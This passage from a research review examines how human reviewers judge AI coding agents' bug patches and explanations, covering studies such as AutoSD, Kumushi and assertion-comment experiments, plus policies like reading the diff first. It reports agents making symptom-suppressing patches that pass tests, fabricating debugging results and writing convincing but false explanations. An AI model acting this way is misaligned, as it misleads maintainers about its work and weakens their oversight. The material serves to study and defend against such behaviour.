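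Fourteen students and six professional developers each judged six patches. All six made the originally failing test pass, but two were incorrect. Each participant saw explanations for three of the six, chosen at random. Of the 12 patches in the study, participants judged seven more accurately with the explanation and two less accurately. Five of those seven were for the six real bugs in the set; the other bugs were artificial. The explanations did not significantly change how long reviews took.

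This is encouraging, but each comparison had only about five people per group, so one answer could change a group's accuracy by 20 percentage points. Only 40 of the 120 judgements were about incorrect patches.

Two of the patches suggest when an explanation helps. For one, AutoSD set a breakpoint on a line that the test never ran, and the model then began attributing the failure to the test. The patch was wrong, and the explanation had little to do with it. Participants rated the explanation unhelpful, yet those who saw it judged the patch more accurately, perhaps because it showed how weak the patch's basis was. For the other patch, the participants who answered wrongly had accepted AutoSD's reasoning without much scrutiny. A current agent might well explain the first mistake more fluently, and reviewers would then be less able to see that the patch had a weak basis.

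### Deliberately wrong explanations

More recent evidence on wrong explanations comes from a task close to patch review. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers a series of functions, each with an assertion about its result, and asked them whether the assertion was correct for the function. Some assertions came with a comment that described the assertion exactly, added a condition, omitted one, or did both.

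One function returns the sorted, unique elements that two lists share. For the lists `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, it correctly returns `[1]`. A faulty assertion in the study looks reasonable on a quick reading, but it keeps the duplicate from the first list, so it compares this answer with `[1, 1]` and fails.

Participants correctly judged 74 per cent of the correct assertions but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. They were about equally confident in both cases. Comments gave no overall benefit. With a poor comment, the odds of a correct judgement were 0.58 times the odds with an exact one. For example, if people were right 65 per cent of the time with exact comments, they would be right about 52 per cent of the time with poor ones. Poor comments also raised average confidence to 4.25 out of 5, from 3.99 with no comment.

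Kaufman and Murali compared the accuracy of people who saw poor comments with that of people who saw exact ones, so the result doesn't show that a poor comment is worse than none. They measured the rise in confidence against the group that saw no comments. The worry for maintainers is that a bad explanation may add confidence without adding accuracy. However, the study used short functions and assertions rather than patches, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to pull requests.

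A longer explanation can also increase trust. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026), 34 people with programming experience decided whether to accept nine small Python changes. GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting each change. Depending on the condition, participants saw only the recommendation, the recommendation with reasons, or the recommendation with reasons and detailed notes on the relevant lines.

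Average trust was 3.41 out of 5 with the bare recommendation, 3.77 with reasons and 3.99 with the detailed notes. Only the difference between the bare recommendation and the detailed notes remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Agreement with the model was highest with reasons, at 89.2 per cent, so the detailed notes may have led some people to question the recommendation. But the agreement score counts following a wrong recommendation the same as following a right one, so it can't show whether the notes helped anyone catch a mistake.

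### Kumushi and the blind comparison

Trained reviewers can often tell a repair from a suppression without an explanation of the patch. The best evidence is the evaluation of Kumushi, the agent from the libxml2 case. Wang, Basque and colleagues designed Kumushi after studying 24 bugs that an earlier agent, PatchAgent, had failed to patch in ten attempts each. For nine of the bugs, PatchAgent never examined the right location. For another nine, it examined the right line but edited something else.

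Kumushi starts with one input that crashes the program. For 12 hours, a fuzzer mutates this input and keeps the variants that still cause a crash. Kumushi replays the variants and records every function that runs before each crash. Variants of one input tend to reach the same fault through different execution paths, so the recordings can reveal a faulty function that the crash report doesn't list. Kumushi also collects the functions on the crash stack and others that static analysis links to them.

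It then ranks these functions by how much evidence connects them with the crash. Related clues belong to one family, so that several records of the same event don't count as independent evidence. If the clues in family f have weights w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ …, the family's score is

s_f = min(c_f, w₁ + α(w₂ + w₃ + …)),

where α is less than 1 and discounts the weaker clues, and c_f caps the family's contribution. The function's overall score is

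s = 1 − ∏(1 − s_f),

with the product taken over all families. The paper gives an example in which a program uses memory it has already freed. The function `do_close` appears on the crash stack (weight 0.85) and in the records of where the program freed the memory (0.90) and allocated it (0.65). The last two clues belong to one family. With α = 0.25 they add up to 1.06, which the cap reduces to 0.95. The overall score is 1 − 0.15 × 0.05, or 0.9925. A function that appears only on the crash stack scores 0.85.

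A language model receives the source code of the 20 highest-ranked functions, the crash report and guidelines on what makes a good fix. It revises its patch until the program compiles, no longer crashes on the original input and passes the project's tests.

Wang, Basque and colleagues tested Kumushi on 178 vulnerabilities from 30 C and C++ projects, and ran all the competing tools on the same model, GPT-5.2. After a further 12 hours of fuzzing, 152 of Kumushi's patches still passed every automatic check, about the same as Codex's 153 and more than PatchAgent's 128.

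Eight graduate students with experience in vulnerability research then examined the patches that had passed, with three of them rating each bug. They reproduced the crash, worked out its root cause, judged each patch separately and then compared the two. The comparison was blind, with the patches labelled "tool_a" and "tool_b" until the rating was over. For the 144 bugs with a passing patch from both tools, the majority of raters preferred Kumushi's patch 68 times (47 per cent) and Codex's 39 times (27 per cent), and rated 37 pairs as equal. The automatic checks had not shown this 20-point margin. If the tools were equally good, such an uneven split of the 107 decided cases would be unlikely (p = 0.0065). Pairs of raters agreed on 68 per cent of the comparisons (kappa = 0.54), so individual verdicts were often debatable.

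The margin doesn't mean that Kumushi repaired 20 per cent more root causes, because raters could prefer the more precise of two root-cause fixes. The raters separately labelled 84.9 per cent of Kumushi's passing patches and 77.8 per cent of Codex's as root-cause fixes, a difference that was not statistically significant. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of Kumushi's method of finding causes, because Codex received no guidelines on fix quality and Kumushi cost an average of $4.02 per bug, compared with $0.86 for Codex.

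Codex did better than Kumushi on one fault in mruby's compiler. The compiler replaced a two-byte instruction with a three-byte one after it had set the target of a jump. The jump then landed in the middle of an instruction, and the virtual machine eventually read past the end of a table. Codex wrote its own tool to display the compiled instructions, noticed the one-byte shift and added the missing condition to the compiler. Kumushi couldn't trace the crash back through the compiled code, so it added a check in the virtual machine.

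The published protocol doesn't mention showing the raters any message from either tool. They judged the patches from the code, the crash and, for reference, the developers' fix. Few maintainers would have time for this much work. The paper estimates about 16 minutes per patch, but takes that figure from Tao and colleagues, whose participants were debugging. At that rate, three ratings of each of the 305 patches would take about 244 hours.

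### Reading the diff before the explanation

In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46 per cent of developers worried that relying too heavily on AI during review would make reviews shallower. Respondents offered useful strategies for the other severe challenges they named, but not for this one.

One simple policy is to have reviewers read the diff before the agent's explanation, so that they form their own view of the change first. In the token example, a diff that catches `TokenExpired` and returns `True` shows that the verifier now accepts expired tokens. When the reviewer then reads "fixed the unit mismatch", they can see that nothing in the diff converts the units. If they read the explanation first, they already have a believable diagnosis in mind and may look only for code that seems to fit it.

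Some of AutoSD's student participants chose to think through the patch first and then compare their thoughts with the explanation. Research on model reviewers also gives some support for this order, though people may respond differently. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that the framing of a pull request can change whether a model reports a flaw, and that withholding the description restored detection in all affected cases.

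The policy would be easy to build into review software. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a trial at Meta in which reviews took longer because reviewers felt obliged to check the AI-generated patches they saw. Meta then collapsed the patches by default but let reviewers open them. A project could collapse an agent's description in the same way, but it would also have to hide the title, since a title like "Fix unit mismatch in token expiry" already contains the claim.

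The order should matter most when the suppression is visible in the diff, as with a deleted assertion or a swallowed exception. It would help less with the PatchBench case in mruby, where the added check looks sensible by itself and nothing in the diff points to the faulty compiler. Explanations can also direct attention. One AutoSD participant read the explanation first because it "helped me identify which part of the code to look at".

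None of these experiments with human reviewers varied whether people saw the diff or the explanation first. The case for reading the diff first is therefore an inference from how people and models react to explanations in general. A direct test would have to vary the order and also check whether reviewers who spot a suppressed symptom in the diff keep their verdict after reading a confident explanation of the fix.

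### Requiring a fuller causal explanation

The opposite approach is to ask the agent for more explanation, which reviewers seem to want. In the survey behind *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), respondents were less willing to accept AI-generated changes than human ones without further explanation, even after the automated checks had passed. This was true of all eight types of change. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing its behaviour, 146 respondents rated the AI-generated change lower than the human one and 21 rated it higher. These answers don't show whether more explanation improves reviewers' decisions.

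At best, such a policy would make the agent commit to claims that a reviewer can check. The agent would have to identify the first incorrect state, the line that produces it, and why the change prevents it for every affected input. In the PatchBench case, it would have to say where the malformed argument list came from. A true answer would lead the reviewer to the compiler. If the answer was vague, the reviewer would have grounds to send the patch back. The agent might also find the real fault while trying to answer.

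How reviewers respond depends largely on how easily they can check the answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a research review by Fok and Weld, who concluded that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. It also cites five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people engaged more with the task when checking was easier or the stakes were higher. Making an explanation longer may do little by itself. In the AutoSD study, only one of the six professional developers was satisfied with AutoSD's explanations. The professionals found them too wordy and said that, without a link to the specification, the explanations needed rigorous checking and had limited value even then.

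The AutoSD paper also gives a reason to demand recorded results instead of prose. When the tool actually ran its debugging experiments, patches were 12.4 percentage points more likely to pass the tests if the model had marked the debugging as complete. When the model made up the results, patches marked this way were 11 points less likely to pass. Executable explanations make further use of real runs, but they can't replace a reviewer. Those of Kang and colleagues rejected 105 of 245 incorrect patches, along with 19 of 151 correct ones.

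The main danger is that a fuller explanation of a false diagnosis may be more convincing while still being false. An agent that sincerely believes clock drift caused the token to be rejected can explain that theory in detail. Maintainers already accept pull requests far less often when the descriptions don't match the code, so an agent that learned to write better descriptions might get more patches merged without fixing more bugs.

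To test whether the policy works, researchers would need to show reviewers correct and suppressing patches, with true and false explanations in short and full versions, and record which patches the reviewers accept. They would also need to check whether agents write better patches when they have to explain the cause. Detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent in the acceptance of suppressing patches would take nearly 400 independent judgements per condition, at the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. The AutoSD study had 40 judgements of incorrect patches in total. Kaufman and Murali's participants made about 860 judgements, but all concerned assertions.
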